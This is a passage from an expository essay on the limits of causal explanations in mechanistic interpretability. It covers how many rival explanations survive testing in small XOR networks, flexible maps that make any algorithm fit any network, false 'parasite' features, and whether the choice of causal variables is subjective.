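How a control achieves the match also matters. Saha and colleagues suggest temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities without changing how the words rank. If a model always picks the most likely word, temperature scaling can't change its answer, so doing better than this control proves very little. They also suggest random noise, which is a fairer comparison because it can change which word ranks first. But a control that matched every output probability would be useless, because it would produce the same behaviour by definition.

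### Many explanations can pass

Even if a causal explanation passes every test we try, other, incompatible explanations might pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many do in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that connect inputs to the output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted the units of each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that could represent the algorithms'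 intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

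This is partly because XOR is a very easy test. Apart from noise, it has only four inputs, and so only 16 combinations of base and source. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Richer tasks should therefore rule out more explanations, but there is no evidence that they would leave only one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one in these experiments either.

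Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. This is reasonable for an engineer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which algorithm the unmodified network uses, because the surviving candidates disagree about that.

The difficulty is smaller for a single statistic at a single site. Suppose two statistics both satisfy realization independence over the same activations, and different values of each give different outputs. Any two activations with the same value of the first statistic then have the same output, so they also have the same value of the second. The two statistics therefore group the activations identically and differ only in their labels, like the norm and the squared norm. Rival explanations may remain possible if they concern other sites or intermediate steps, or if the experimenter tested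 too few activations to tell the statistics apart.

An explanation can also pass because it specifies very little. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and compared several accounts of its intermediate steps. The account in which one variable holds the complete sum was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it doesn't specify the order in which the network adds the numbers. Accounts in which the network first adds two of the numbers were only partly accurate in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues therefore applied different accounts to different inputs, and reported how many inputs these accounts covered as well as how accurate they were.

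Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation without choosing one. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Their similarity score was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. This is promising, but using the method on real models requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task, so it still relies on earlier causal experiments.

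### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

Another problem arises when researchers learn the variable from data instead of fixing its formula in advance. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map from activations to an algorithm's variables can be any one-to-one function, then any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that there are countably many inputs, different inputs always produce different activations, every layer has some activation leading to each output, and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

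Roughly, the proof works because the activation still identifies the input exactly, so a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. It can find the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input, then supply an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts.

The researchers found such maps in Pythia language models, which they tested on naming the person who receives something. With a flexible map, interchange interventions matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. In a random network, the map must supply the ability to do the task, so its success is not evidence of an algorithm in the network.

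But the flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a good safeguard, though the researchers have no principled rule for how complex a map may be. They suggest using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network represents the variable linearly.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that these maps look contrived, but that a strict interventionist has no grounds for rejecting them, because they give perfect control over the network. Excluding them requires some other reason, such as a view about which variables are natural or about what it takes for a network to represent something. The paper also says the maps were too hard to learn even with multilayer reversible networks, but this was true only for an algorithm that copies the first input.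 The networks learned the maps for the other algorithms well.

The mechanism claim is about what the network does without an intervention, and perfect control through an elaborate map is poor evidence for that. The reply is still right that control alone can't exclude the maps.

Restricting the maps to linear ones reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* describes a hypothetical language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender and connects to nothing. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man could then change "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender. The researchers found similar false features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal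 Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even if two models agree under every corresponding intervention, this may not show where the detailed model represents each coarse variable.

A norm or a participation ratio has a fixed formula, so researchers have no map to adjust. But they can still get a false positive by trying many formulas and reporting the one that works. If they test 20 statistics that have no effect, using a 5% significance threshold, we should expect about one to appear to have one by chance. Researchers should choose the formula before the test or repeat the test on new inputs.

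### Is the choice of variables subjective?

In 2026 some researchers concluded more generally that the choice of causal variables is irreducibly subjective. Causal methods begin with a list of variables and cannot themselves show that it is the right list. Even the restriction to linear maps is a modelling choice. To claim that an attention head makes a model truthful, someone has to decide what counts as truthful and check whether the label fits examples. On this view, researchers should publish both their code and how people labelled the examples.

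The argument is convincing for concepts like truthfulness. Two careful people can disagree about whether a misleading but literally accurate answer is truthful, and no intervention on a network will settle the disagreement. The argument is also right that no formal procedure guarantees a complete list of rival explanations. An experimenter who never thinks to vary an activation's direction may never discover that the norm is the wrong variable.

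It is much less convincing about a statistic with a formula. Suppose that, in the network y = h₁, one researcher favours the norm as the cause of the output and another favours h₁. Their preferences may be subjective, but both will find that the output varies from −0.6 to 0.6 across the three activations with norm 1 and never varies when h₁ is fixed. Once they agree on the site, the outcome and the admissible activations, the network determines which activations have the same effect.

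Those agreements involve judgement, as do the equivalence margin and the choice of kernel. But researchers can state these choices and repeat the analysis with different ones. If the norm explains 0% of the variance with one set of directions, 9% with another and 100% with a third, the result depends on the choice of directions. If a statistic passes with every reasonable set, disagreement about which set to use is no reason to reject the result.
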